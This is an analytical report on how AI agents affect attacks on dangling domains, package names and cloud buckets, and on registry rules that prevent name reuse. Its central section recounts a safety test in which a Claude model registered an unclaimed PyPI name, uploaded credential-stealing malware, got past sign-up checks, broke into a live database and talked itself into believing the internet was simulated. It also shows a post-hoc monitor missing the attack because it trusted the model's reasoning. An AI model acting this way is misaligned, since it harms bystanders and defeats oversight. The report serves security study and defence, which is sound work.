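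There is still little evidence from real companies. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* (2026) reports that researchers examined llms.txt files, which websites publish as guides for AI agents, and found references to unclaimed names on 120 domains. When the researchers registered one such package name, a coding agent at a Fortune 500 company contacted their server in under an hour, according to The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026). The name came from a published file rather than a model's memory, but the agent would have installed an invented name the same way unless the agent's owner had limited what it may install.

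## Estimating what AI agents change in the cost

Attackers who claim these names can also use agents. Whether this makes attacks more common depends on what limited attackers before. The published evidence suggests that finding and registering names already took little effort or money. Agents probably save attackers the most work in checking doubtful cases, though nobody has measured how much.

### A simple account of costs and gains

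The expected profit of an attacker who claims names in bulk is roughly:

Profit = N × f × v − (S + M × k + N × c + R)

N is the number of names the attacker claims, f is the share of them that anyone still follows, and v is the average value of one such name's followers. S is the cost of searching, M is the number of candidates the attacker checks, k is the cost of each check, and c is the cost of claiming one name. R is the chance of getting caught multiplied by what the attacker would then lose.

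| Term | What agents change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Names claimed (N) | Probably more, mostly with few followers | Indirect |
| Share still followed (f) | No clear change | Weak |
| Value of the followers (v) | Higher where the follower is an agent that can run commands | Exposure, but no measured losses |
| Searching (S) | Little, because scripts were already cheap | Fairly good |
| Each check (k) | Probably the largest saving | One study without a comparison |
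| Each claim (c) | Saves minutes but not fees | Registrars' published terms |
| Getting caught (R) | Unclear, with effects in both directions | Two exposed operations |

### Searching with ordinary scripts

An attacker searches for dangling references by comparing long lists of names with what registries and DNS servers return. Ordinary programs do this well. Without using agents, one academic team found over 700,000 domains pointing to available cloud addresses. Frieß and colleagues filtered more than 87 million names over three years to keep their own list current.

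The attackers whom the researchers observed between 2020 and 2023 had also automated their work. They uploaded nearly 500 million pages, an average of about 31,800 per site. The researchers traced the hijacks to some 1,800 sets of attacker infrastructure, with an average of about a dozen hijacks each. The number of names hijacked at any one time kept rising from late 2021 to 2023. A further rise since then would therefore not be enough to show that agents caused it.

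The same study found no hijacks on Google's cloud, which gives its resources random names. DNS records pointing there are as easy to find as any others, so the difficulty of claiming the names probably deterred attackers.

Finding names that language models invent is cheap too. Churilov estimates that the model queries for a sweep like the one in the study cost about $1,160. The sweep yielded 2,282 invented names, or about 51 cents each, and publishing a package under one is free. Yet only about 1% of the names were registered within six months. Among those that had never been public, half of the registrations came after more than 12 weeks. The low cost of searching has not led to a rush of registrations, either because few attackers have tried it or because they don't expect enough followers.

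Sabin (2026), in *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation*, argues that agents don't need to invent new attacks because they can speed up existing ones. For dangling references, searching was already fast, so agents could save more time on the later steps.

### Silent Push's test on 12,527 domains

The main public test of AI on dangling references is Silent Push's 2026 study of subdomains. It covered 12,527 domains of governments, banks, car makers, drug companies and other organisations that accept flaw reports from outsiders. The company found 85,254 dangling records, an average of 6.8 per domain. The records were very unevenly spread, and one car maker had 1,437 dangling CNAME records under a single domain.

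| What Silent Push counted | Count | Share of all dangling records | Share of those worth review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw dangling records | 85,254 | 100% | |
| Records worth review | 16,544 | 19.4% | 100% |
| Takeovers reported as automated | About 4,000 | 4.7% | 24% |
| Not claimable | 4,925 | 5.8% | 30% |
| The rest, by subtraction | About 7,600 | 8.9% | 46% |

Four in five raw records dropped out before anyone considered a takeover, and the automated takeovers amount to about one in 21 raw records. Quoting 85,254 as the number of subdomains open to attack greatly overstates the result.

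The study is unclear about whether its categories overlap. In rounded figures, it describes 16,000 dangling subdomains, of which 4,000 were automated takeovers, 7,000 needed further steps and 5,000 were safe because of a provider's safeguards. These groups add up to 16,000, which suggests that they are separate, but the text also describes the 5,000 as part of the 7,000.

If the groups are separate, 7,000 cases remain unresolved, and a stranger could have claimed between 4,000 and 11,000 subdomains. If the 5,000 are part of the 7,000, the range narrows to 4,000–6,000, but then the study doesn't account for another 5,000. Silent Push's *Danglegeddon Report 2026* (2026) repeats the rounded figures with the same ambiguity. The company also describes a step that left only "several hundred domains". This may be consistent with 4,000 subdomains, since one domain can have hundreds of them, but the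 study doesn't connect the two numbers.

It is also uncertain how many subdomains the company actually took over. A webinar advertisement, Silent Push's *Find your vulnerable subdomains before AI agents take them over* (2026), gives the number as 4,000 "in hours". The study says the researchers "automated the takeover" of 4,000, which could also mean that they had a program ready to do it. It describes only four takeovers in detail, one in each of four sectors. SecurityWeek's *‘DangleGeddon’* quotes the notice the researchers posted, which said they were holding the subdomain only to prevent abuse.

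The study's main weakness as evidence about AI is that nobody did the same work without it. Silent Push used Claude Opus 5 and reports having a complete takeover script within hours. But the dangling records came from the company's own database. Silent Push looks up every hostname it knows each day and calls the records a by-product of that routine. An attacker without such a database would have to buy or build one first.

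The model's contribution to the script may also have been small. If it saved a programmer four working days, for example, that would be about half a minute for each of the 4,000 names.

Silent Push sells access to its database and recommends it in the study, so it benefits if readers think the danger is great. Its estimates of damage deserve little weight, though this is no reason to reject its counts. The company extrapolates from Microsoft's large share of each sector and the cost of past cyberattacks to possible losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars for drug companies alone. None of the four takeovers tested any step of this reasoning. Silent Push concedes that a hijacked subdomain is not an intrusion, and that an attacker could reach internal systems only if the organisation had made separate mistakes, such as weak login checks.

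### Judging doubtful cases

Agents may matter more for the 7,000 cases that needed further steps. No study reports how long a person takes to check each case or what they are paid, so assume five minutes and $30 an hour. The work would then take 583 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks, and cost about $17,500. That is more than the $12,000 it would cost to claim 4,000 cloud resources at $3 each, roughly what researchers have paid.

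A script can handle a provider that always returns the same error for a free name. It does worse when a provider blocks some deleted names, changes its rules or returns an unfamiliar page, because a person then has to work out what the response means. Checking by hand limits how many names a team can cover. Schmidt and colleagues manually checked fewer than 5% of the abandoned GitHub addresses they found.

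An agent that can read documentation and interpret an odd response could do much of this work. The best evidence so far comes from Silent Push, whose researchers worked with AI to identify several hosting providers they had not known were vulnerable. These providers accept a customer's domain without proof that the customer controls it. The company gives no error rate, so the accuracy of the AI's judgement is unknown. An attacker can tolerate many errors, though, because a wrong guess usually leads to a failed registration at worst.

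Cheaper checks justify pursuing names that would not have been worth a person's time. Most of these names probably have few followers. In Eriksen's study of missing npm commands, ten of the 128 names accounted for 89% of the downloads. Claiming all 128 instead of those ten would give an attacker nearly 13 times as many names but only about an eighth more downloads.

However, nobody could have identified the ten in advance, because the number of references to a name was a poor guide to its downloads. An attacker who can check and claim names with little effort can take all 128 and see which ones bring traffic. Agents may therefore increase the number of claimed names much faster than they increase the harm, while still making an attacker more likely to get one of the few names with many downloads.

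### Registrars that sell to AI assistants

In 2026 several registrars began to let AI assistants buy domains. Cloudflare's *Register domains wherever you build* (2026) introduced a service that lets an agent search for a name, check its price and register it within seconds. The example prices run from $8.57 a year for a .com domain to $11.00 for a .app domain, with no markup on the registry's fee. Cloudflare instructs agents to ask the user before buying, but leaves the agent's designer responsible for enforcing this. webhosting.today's *AI agents can now register domains no human required* (2026) notes that the announcement doesn't describe a spending limit for each agent or an approval process.

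Two weeks later, Cloudflare (2026) and the payment company Stripe let agents open Cloudflare accounts as well. A person must accept the terms of service, and the agent never receives the card number. By default, Stripe limits an agent's spending to $100 a month with any one provider, enough for 11 .com domains at Cloudflare's example price.

Other registrars have set different limits. OSIR's *Your AI Agent Can Now Buy the Domain Too* (2026) gives an example price of $10.39 for a .com domain, plus a 20-cent ICANN fee and card processing, and promises that the assistant will always wait for the user's approval. According to Domain Brief's *Wenn der KI-Agent Transfersperren setzt*, GoDaddy's tool for agents can check and suggest names but can't buy them. OpusDNS, a platform for registrars, lets agents change domains that a customer already holds, but the customer has to confirm each change outside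 the chat. The confirmation works once, only for that exact change, and expires after about five minutes. (The article's author does some consulting for OpusDNS.)

Such confirmations protect account holders from an agent that misunderstands them or that someone else has manipulated. They don't protect anyone who follows a dangling reference, because an attacker who runs the agent will approve the purchase.

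Still, these services save an attacker little. OSIR suggests that its customers save about two minutes per purchase. At $30 an hour, that is worth $1, or about a tenth of the domain's price, which has not changed. Professional buyers of expired domains already had services that automatically register names as soon as they become available. Infoblox priced one criminal group's expired domains at about $2,700 each, so a fee of about $10 clearly did not hold that group back.

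Package names are free, and watchTowr paid less than $3 for each abandoned bucket. For these classes, an agent may save the most work by opening accounts, a step that Holzbauer and colleagues could not automate on GitHub. Cloudflare's arrangement with Stripe removes that step for one provider, but only for users whose identity Stripe has confirmed.

A better agent can find more claimable names, but it can't claim names that a provider or registry withholds. Silent Push found 4,925 records unclaimable and suggests that providers' safeguards may protect them. AWS ties some bucket names to a single account, and no other customer can claim those.

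### Followers that act on what they read

Agents may also change how much a name is worth, because some of the users who follow references to it are now agents. Antipov (2026), in *Домен умер, но поисковик о нём помнит* ("The domain has died, but the search engine remembers it"), describes a study by the company AIR Security, which ran about 2,000 searches of the kind that AI assistants make and examined about 6,500 websites. It found 36 domains, or about 0.6%, that were no longer registered but still appeared in the search results. Anyone who registered one could put instructions for AI agents on a page that a search engine still returns.

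The value of such a follower to an attacker depends on what it is allowed to do. An assistant that only summarises web pages might give its user a wrong answer. One that can run commands might run the attacker's code, whereas a person with the same search results would at least have to read the commands and copy them. AIR Security described a possible attack but gave no evidence of mass abuse, so the study is evidence of a higher potential value, not a measurement of it. The study also suggests that some repairs are cheap. If all 36 domains were ordinary .com names, registering them defensively at Cloudflare's example price would cost about $310 a year.

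There is less reason to think that agents have greatly increased the number of followers. The invented command that spread to 237 repositories brought in only two or three downloads a day, even though it appeared mainly in files written for agents.

The value of a name also depends on who claims it. SecurityWeek suggests that a mass takeover would appeal to a hostile state that wants disruption rather than to criminals who want money. A state might ignore a loss that would deter a criminal, but Silent Push's study contains no evidence that any state has attempted such an attack.

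### Criminal use and the risk of getting caught

News coverage and security companies' research up to early December 2026 appear to contain no documented case of criminals using an AI agent to find or claim dangling names. This is only weak evidence that nobody does it, because a hijacked page rarely shows how the attacker found the name. The companies that run the models can see more, so the first documented case may well come from their misuse reports.

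The nearest case is a fake postal shop described in Unit 42's study of invented domains. Somebody built the shop with AI help, but nothing shows that AI chose its domain name. A Claude model did claim a package name, but in a test rather than a criminal operation, as the next section describes.

Criminals do use agents for other work, and two cases show how this can affect the risk of getting caught. Unit 42 could study one attacker's campaign because the attacker's agent had mistakenly started a file server in its own home directory, publicly exposing the tools and session logs. According to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, the attacker had also set up OpenAI's coding agent, but OpenAI's safeguards blocked requests that broke the company's rules, and OpenAI eventually disabled a linked account. The attacker used a different model for the campaign.

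In the other case, Trend Micro obtained 200 session logs covering about a month of a Russian-speaking criminal's work with an AI agent. The logs recorded password cracking, attacks on online shops and plans for a telephone fraud. Such logs can therefore become detailed evidence against the person who used the agent. But this criminal controlled a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, with three text files totalling about five kilobytes. Trend Micro warns that shutting down such a system achieves less if the criminal can quickly rebuild it.

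Agents may thus make exposure more likely and the loss of servers less costly. Nobody has estimated the size of either effect, and these two cases provide no evidence about operations that stayed hidden.

### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can use the same models, and they start with better information. DevToCash's *Build a Dangling DNS Agent* (2026) describes an agent for Amazon customers that goes through an organisation's DNS records and checks whether one of its own accounts still owns each target. This check, which an outsider can't make, settles many of the doubtful cases that take up an attacker's time. But defenders could already use this easier method without agents, so agents may reduce the work of checking less for them than for attackers.

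Repairs are often cheaper than attacks. An organisation can delete a DNS record without paying anyone, and in Cloudflare's .com example, renewal and registration both cost $8.57. OpusDNS's tool can list the domains that expire in the next 30 days and apply a change, such as a renewal, to up to 1,000 domains at once. This could help a lot if an organisation loses domains because it forgets to renew them.

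A defender who deletes a record that is still in use breaks a working service, while an attacker who misjudges a name loses almost nothing. DevToCash's agent therefore submits its repairs as proposed changes, which a person can review before they take effect. An agent can produce hundreds of these proposals in a day, but somebody still has to find time to approve them.

A defender facing a determined attacker also has to find every dangling reference. Silent Push found 221 dangling CNAME records at one US federal agency. If the agency had a 99% chance of finding each one, independently, it would miss about two on average and have only an 11% chance of missing none. One missed record may be enough for an attacker who wants that particular agency. Partial success is worth much more against spammers who take whatever they find, because removing 99% of the records removes most of their opportunities.

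The records defenders miss are often ones they have forgotten. Silent Push argues that an organisation that scans its own systems finds only what it already knows it owns, and that the most dangerous records belong to teams that reorganised years ago. The company sells the alternative, a view from outside, but its argument is sound. An agent like DevToCash's can check only the accounts and DNS records it has been given access to, so it may never check a domain that came with an acquired company.

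Attackers can also spread their costs over more domains than owners can. One search covered all 12,527 domains in Silent Push's study, whereas each owner would have to set up a separate check and act on the result. Organisations without security staff are likely to gain least, even if the software is free.

Defenders may gain the most from speed. Frieß and colleagues measured each hijack from the first malicious page they saw until the owner corrected the DNS record, and a third lasted more than 65 days. Attackers were already fast, so daily checks by an agent could save owners far more time than agents could save attackers. No study has yet measured whether they do, and the checks would help only with records the owner controls, not with copies of an old address in other people's files.

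## The test in which a Claude model claimed a package name

The clearest public case of an AI agent acting on a dangling reference comes from a safety test that went wrong. Anthropic was measuring how well its Claude models could break into computer systems. After reading instructions that named an unpublished Python package, Claude Mythos 5 registered the name on the real PyPI and uploaded malware under it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the case on 30 July, along with two others in which Claude models had broken into real systems.

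### From setup instructions to PyPI

The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. An outside company, Irregular, had built the exercise around a fictional firm. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access but set no limits on where it could look. A misconfiguration had actually given the model internet access, and neither company had noticed. As usual in such tests, the model ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in released models.

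The run consisted of 1,881 actions, such as commands and web requests. By about action 30 the model had reached the internet with credentials it found inside the exercise. It also found a document telling a fictional company's new developers to install a package that did not exist on PyPI. If the model published a package under that name, the company's systems would presumably install it, and by action 69 the model had decided to publish one.

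To publish the package, the model needed a PyPI account, which required an email address. The email services it tried required a phone number. The model looked for a free number, then tried several ways of getting money for one, all of which failed. It eventually found an email service that PyPI accepted, opened the account, and began publishing at around action 1,400. The package was designed to collect credentials from any machine that installed it.

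PyPI's automatic security checks removed the package, but 15 real systems had already installed and run it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs packages to look for malware. The scanner exposed the company's credentials, and the model used them to get into a live database. The model was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

### Corrections to the figures

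Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, counts three versions of the malicious package, whereas the July post mentions only one package. It originally said the package was online for about 90 minutes, but a correction the next day shortened this to less than an hour, close to the "roughly one hour" in the July post.

Anthropic now believes that all 15 systems belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolated environments to inspect them. As far as anyone knows, no ordinary developer installed the package.

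Neither account gives the date of the run. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628*, Anthropic said only that the earliest incident in its July post dated from April, so outsiders can't tell how long the intrusion went unnoticed. Anthropic found it on 24 July, a day after starting to review 141,006 test runs. It began that review only because OpenAI had just disclosed a break-in by its own models. By the time of the July post, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected anything.

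### How the model explained away the evidence

Before each action, the model wrote out its reasoning, so there is a record of what it claimed to believe. At action 81 it remarked that PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". It then reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". But it decided that the internet it had reached was probably simulated, and it never seriously reconsidered.

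The model had poor reasons for thinking the environment was staged. It did not recognise the certificate authorities that vouched for the websites it visited, though they were genuine, and it took the year on the systems' clocks, 2026, as another sign. When the security scanners began installing its package, it described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

To test whether the model could have recognized that its results came from real systems, Anthropic showed each result separately to a fresh copy of the model, without the earlier text. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly read only three results, about 1%, that way. The comparison probably overstates the model's bias. The copies presumably hadn't seen the prompt's false statement that there was no internet, which gave the original model some reason to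 discount what it saw. They were also asked directly, whereas the model in the run often wrote nothing about whether a result was real.

The model's doubts faded even as it saw much more of the real internet, which is harder to excuse. Anthropic paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to the plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to about 88% of its answers. The figure had fallen to about 15% by action 250, and it was close to zero when the model published the package.

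When the researchers restarted the run just before the decision to publish and added signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it continued with the plan about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, and not a replica, kept the model from uploading by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload in 22% of replays.

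Reminding the model which systems were in scope usually made it stop, but the effect faded within a few turns. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when it had just read the reminder, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since reading it. The researchers call this a momentum effect and suspect it also shaped how the model interpreted new evidence.

Training may have made a simulation seem the natural explanation. Many of Claude's training tasks take place on mock websites, and in a small share of them Mythos 5 had justified reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning, correctly, that nothing was real. Anthropic suspects that its models tend to assume a simulation when they are unsure, but it found no single cause for the behaviour. It does think it was a mistake to leave out some training tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish.

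### Anthropic's change of mind

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a test). In its view, people had told the model something false and the model had acted on it, "arguably reasonably". The company already conceded that Mythos 5 had gone further than it ideally should have.

On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still blamed poor operational security, but it also blamed the models for bending their reasoning to suit a conclusion and for being willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The September assessment calls the PyPI run the most worrying of the incidents. In it, Anthropic also admits that its July claims about what the model believed were too strong, because they relied on the model's own statements.

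The replays support the later reading. If a false belief fully explained the upload, evidence against that belief should have made the upload less likely, but only indisputable evidence did. The belief still mattered somewhat, because an unambiguous correction stopped the original plan. Anthropic also tried to read the model's internal activity and found hints of doubts that the model had not written down. It treats these hints as weak evidence because the tools it used can produce false explanations.

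The July reading is still right about prevention, since a properly sealed test would have kept the package off PyPI whatever the model believed. Anthropic maintains this too, and found no sign that the model had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what it had done.

All of this evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own model. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate, with access to transcripts and staff. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR does not appear to have published any findings on the case by early December. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's view of a related document, but it is based only on that document, so it does not check the PyPI investigation. Anthropic has at least published the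 transcript of the run.

### A made-up name on a real registry

The setup instructions were for a fictional company, but they referred to a package name that nobody had claimed on the real PyPI. Whoever wrote them had created a dangling reference, just as someone does by inventing a package for a tutorial example. Anyone who could read the instructions and reach PyPI could claim the name, even though the document was never meant for real developers.

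Anthropic thinks it plausible, but isn't certain, that the exercise intended publishing the package as the solution. If so, a sealed exercise would have needed its own imitation of PyPI; otherwise, a defensive registration would have prevented this claim. In another exercise with a similar fault, the fictional target shared a name with a real company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs. That name was already registered, so it was not a dangling reference, but again nobody had made sure that an invented name could not lead to a real system.

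Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that a test is sealed before each evaluation, and to word limits as instructions instead of descriptions. For example, testers would write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the connection turns out to work, while the description becomes false and the model has to reconcile it with the working connection.

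### Harm to bystanders

The only known installers of the package were security scanners, and none of the installers was following the setup instructions. In the download studies, scanners only inflated the counts, but here one of them was the victim. A stranger who claims a package name can therefore gain something even when nobody follows the instructions, if one scanner runs the code with access to valuable credentials.

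One exposed scanner among 15 is too small a sample to estimate how common this weakness is. Anthropic believes that the company's scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install, which is surprising because its purpose is to find malware in them. The scanner's owner can fix the weakness by keeping credentials that work elsewhere off any machine that runs unknown code.

Fast removal could not have protected that company, because scanners are among the first to install any new package. PyPI took the model's package down in under an hour, compared with ten days for the hijacked ctx package in 2022.

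### Sign-up checks slowed the agent

The requirements for opening an account delayed the model for most of the run. It took about 1,300 actions, or 70% of the total, between deciding to publish and starting to publish. Anthropic reports that the runs in these incidents each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. If the actions took about equally long, the model needed between about seven and 24 hours to get a package onto PyPI, which takes a person with a working email address a few minutes.

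The test partly supports the idea that agents could save attackers the work of opening accounts. The model got an account without a person's help, but slowly, and an attacker who already had an email address would have gained nothing from its persistence. That persistence is more useful where every account needs a new identity, because a person would probably give up or charge for the time.

The checks were also the clearest sign that the model was dealing with a real system. It made its remark about the real internet while trying to get past PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups. Anthropic thinks a human participant who had to go to such lengths would probably have realised that this was no longer an exercise.

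### How often an agent might do this

The case shows that an agent can find an unregistered package name in a document, claim it and use it for an attack without anyone suggesting the method. One run in 141,006 is not a usable estimate of how often this happens, because most of those runs presumably offered no unregistered name to claim. A usable estimate would require the number of runs that gave a model both such a name and a working route to the registry, and that number is missing.

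Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to security. It found no incidents of similar severity beyond the three it had already reported and a fourth it had found in August. This suggests that such attacks are rare in its records. The search is weak evidence about other companies' agents, or about agents whose users want them to attack.

Anthropic also built simulated exercises that no model could solve within the permitted limits. During the runs, an automated examiner tried to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These figures cover faked identities, deception and break-ins as well as claiming names. Whenever the newer models did harm, they had correctly said that the environment was simulated.

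In a narrower but more relevant test, Anthropic started several models from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing the package and looked at their next step. Mythos 5 held back from publishing in about 23% of replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Opus 5 in all of them. However, the newer models were continuing another model's work, and one step doesn't show what they would do over a thousand steps.

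The missing safeguards are another reason not to generalize from this case to ordinary use. The filters on Anthropic's public models would have stopped the session almost immediately, mainly because the instructions described an attack. An agent that finds a dangling reference during normal programming work has no such instructions. But even when given only the actions, the filters flagged more than 40% of the run's steps, and a single flag is enough to end a session.

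One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the attack. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. A company that reviews its agents' logs for unauthorised registrations would do better to judge the commands separately from the agent's explanation.

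## Choosing a registry's rules for free names

PyPI let the Claude model publish under its chosen name because nobody else held that name. A registry could instead refuse such a claim, delay it or attach conditions, but each option burdens some honest users. The large registries have very different rules, even for names that their holders deliberately gave up.

| Registry | When a stranger can take a name its holder gave up | What the registry keeps back |
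|---|---|---|
| Domain registries, generic endings | 35 days after the registrar deletes it | Usually nothing |
| Amazon S3 | After a delay of no fixed length, or never | Names tied to one account, and names that researchers handed over |
| Azure | Depends on the service | Names that researchers reported, and those of some deleted web apps |
| PyPI | At once | Prohibited names, and file names already used |
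| npm | After 24 hours | Names of removed malware, and version numbers already used |
| GitHub, deleted account | After 90 days | Addresses of heavily used repositories |
| GitHub, renamed account | At once | Addresses of heavily used repositories |
| Hugging Face | Once the account is gone | No rule known |

### Limits on deletion and permanent retirement

A registry can prevent strangers from reusing a name by never releasing it. GitHub does this for busy repositories. According to its *Personal account reference*, GitHub permanently retires the combination of username and repository name if people cloned (copied) the repository more than 100 times in the week before the owner deleted the account. It does the same if the repository had more than 100 uses in GitHub's automated build service or was listed in its marketplace for build tools. It also retires the names of public container images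 with more than 5,000 downloads. GitHub uses the same thresholds when an owner renames an account.

The repository test covers a single week. A repository with exactly 100 clones every week, or 5,200 a year, stays claimable, as does one that becomes popular only after its owner has moved. Researchers have also found ways to bypass the mechanism. Checkmarx's *Persistent Threat* describes the fourth, which GitHub has since fixed.

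npm mainly tries to stop names from coming free in the first place. Under its deletion policy, npm lets an author delete a package within 72 hours of publishing it, provided that no other public package depends on it. After that, the package must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. An author who doesn't meet these conditions can mark the package as deprecated. Everyone who installs it then sees a warning, but they still get the original code.

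A download limit suits deleted packages because studies of them found that a few names had nearly all the users. The most downloaded of JFrog's 66 revived PyPI names had about 13,700 downloads a week, the second about 600 and the tenth about 30. A limit of 300 a week would have prevented the deletion of the first two, assuming that demand was similar when their owners removed them. But a package just under the limit could still have 15,000 downloads a year, and npm can't detect the private programs and tutorials that refer to it.

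PyPI has no such limit. *PEP 763* (Woodruff and Challande, 2024) proposed one in October 2024. It would have let owners delete a file, release or project only within 72 hours of upload, with an exception for test versions. After that, owners could only have "yanked" a release, which hides it from new users but keeps it available to anyone who requests that exact version.

Their main concern was broken software. In July 2022, for example, the maintainer of a widely used package deleted it to get rid of a "critical" label, without realising that this would also delete every earlier release. PyPI's administrators restored it by hand. In April 2023 a company deleted its package after a long warning period, found that many customers had missed the warnings, and recreated it. Both names returned to their owners, but under PyPI's general rule a deleted name goes to the first person who asks for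 it. The second package still had about 1.5 million downloads a month in October 2024.

Woodruff and Challande considered npm's conditions for deletion and rejected them for PyPI. PyPI doesn't know which packages depend on which, because a Python package may work out its dependencies by running code during installation. A rule based on dependents also lets anyone block a package's deletion by declaring a dependency on it, and somebody once published an npm package that depended on every other public npm package. They also argued that download limits would not protect specialised packages that few people download but some systems need. This last objection is a weak argument for leaving deletion unrestricted, since a limit that protects only popular packages is still better than none.

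The proposal was withdrawn in September 2025 over doubts that Python's formal proposal process was the right place to set PyPI's policies. Whether PyPI should restrict deletion by users is therefore still open. Of 13 package indexes compared in October 2024, nine barred or restricted such deletion, and only PyPI and three others allowed it freely. Some of those rules may have changed since.

Both indexes retire version numbers or filenames, though not the package name. On npm, nobody can publish the same version of a package twice, even after a deletion. According to PyPI's deletion warning, quoted in *Delete an existing project on pypi and then create one*, a new holder can't reuse the old files' names. A follower who asks for an exact deleted version gets an error instead of the new holder's file, unless the new holder can offer that version in another format. Followers who accept the newest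 version get no protection from this.

### Holding periods

A holding period gives the old holder time to recover a name and followers time to notice that something is broken. Domains have the most developed version, with 35 days between deletion and release.

The length of the block matters a great deal to followers. npm blocks a deleted name for 24 hours, according to *Unpublishing packages from the registry*. A build that runs once a week has about a one in seven chance of running, and failing, in that time. GitHub blocks a deleted account's name for 90 days, during which the same build would fail 12 or 13 times. Neither of npm's pages on deletion mentions reserving the name for its former owner after the 24 hours, so npm's block mostly prevents accidents.

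Even 90 days is short compared with how long references last. References to one abandoned bucket lasted more than nine years. A holding period also does little unless the old name stops working, and after a GitHub rename, a redirect keeps it working. GitHub would have to switch off the redirect for part of the period, as registrars must do with an expired domain's DNS. That would deliberately break working software, which is presumably why GitHub doesn't do it.

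A holding period is only a small inconvenience to honest users, because a legitimate successor just has to wait, so PyPI's lack of one is hard to justify. A contributor to the forum thread *Stop Allowing deleting things from PyPI?* argued that a removed name "should not be available for immediate grab", and suggested that owners of older projects should also have to wait some days before a deletion takes effect.

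### Names tied to one account

A registry can also design names so that no second customer can use them. Amazon began to offer this for storage buckets on 12 March 2026. AWS's *Introducing account regional namespaces for Amazon S3 general purpose buckets* explains that the customer chooses the first part of the name, and the rest is a suffix made up of the account's 12-digit number, the region and a fixed ending. Amazon rejects any other account's request for a name with that suffix. After the customer deletes the bucket, no one else can claim its name, even if old scripts still refer to it.

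The feature costs nothing extra and was available in 37 regions at launch. A company can also set a policy that stops its employees from creating any other kind of bucket. However, the names are longer and clumsier, and every address includes the account's number. In Amazon's Virginia region, the suffix takes up 26 of the 63 characters allowed.

The larger weakness is that customers have to opt in. Ordinary bucket names still exist, and AWS warns that they return to the shared pool after customers delete the buckets. The rule would not have protected any of the references that watchTowr found in 2024. It will prevent more future cases as more customers adopt it, but Amazon has published no adoption figures.

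The random names on Google's cloud have a similar effect. npm's scopes are a version of the same idea. Each scope is a prefix that belongs to one user or organisation, and only that owner can publish packages under it.

Scopes also protect against invented names. Of the 16 npm names that all five models in Churilov's study invented, four are in a scope owned by one organisation. Those four account for 148 of the 209 times (71%) that the models mentioned any of the 16. Outsiders can't register them, even though nobody had put them on a list or foreseen that a model would suggest them. PyPI has no scopes, so the same mistake there produces a name that anyone may be able to register.

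This protection depends on the account name staying with the same owner, and GitHub usernames, for example, can pass to someone else. Amazon's scheme is stronger because Amazon assigns the number, so a stranger can't choose it.

### Proof of control

Proof of control protects an organisation that has deleted a resource at a hosting provider but still has a DNS record pointing there. The provider gives each customer account a code. Before it serves a domain for that account, it looks for the code in the domain's DNS records, where only the domain's holder can put it. A stranger can open an account at the provider and ask for the forgotten subdomain, but can't publish the code.

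Silent Push recommends providers that work this way, names Azure's verification record as an example, and guesses that such checks protected its 4,925 unclaimable records. No study has compared hijacks before and after a provider introduced the check. An honest customer has to add one extra DNS record at setup.

The check doesn't protect addresses under the provider's own domain. A script that downloads from a deleted storage account uses an address that belongs to Microsoft or Amazon, so the customer never had a domain to prove control of. Providers also apply the check unevenly. In 2026, two of Silent Push's four demonstrations used unassigned Azure storage, on subdomains of a US federal body and a French bank.

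Proof of control can also go out of date, because a domain may change hands after its holder passes the check. A registry that relies on such proof has to repeat the check.

### Watching for expired mail domains

PyPI's check on mail domains is one such repetition. When a developer opens an account, PyPI verifies the email address by sending it a link. Until 2025, that one test counted for as long as the account existed, and the person who hijacked ctx in 2022 exploited this.

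PyPI now checks the status of each mail domain every 30 days through a commercial lookup service. It chose that interval because a lapsed domain is then likely to still be in its grace or redemption period at the next check. When a domain enters redemption, PyPI stops treating addresses under it as verified and no longer sends password resets to them.

PyPI withdrew its verification from about 1,500 email addresses in a first batch, and the total had reached more than 1,800 by 18 August 2025. That suggests about 30 more a week over the roughly ten weeks after the first batch. Anyone who bought the domain of one of these addresses could have used the address to request a password reset, though nobody knows how many buyers would have tried.

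The check probably misses some domains. PyPI does not detect a domain that is transferred without expiring, and assumes that the buyer and seller are cooperating. But a domain that a registrar auctions after expiry never enters redemption, and its former holder may not know about the sale. Some country-code domains have a redemption period shorter than 30 days, or none, so the check could miss an expiry that falls between two queries.

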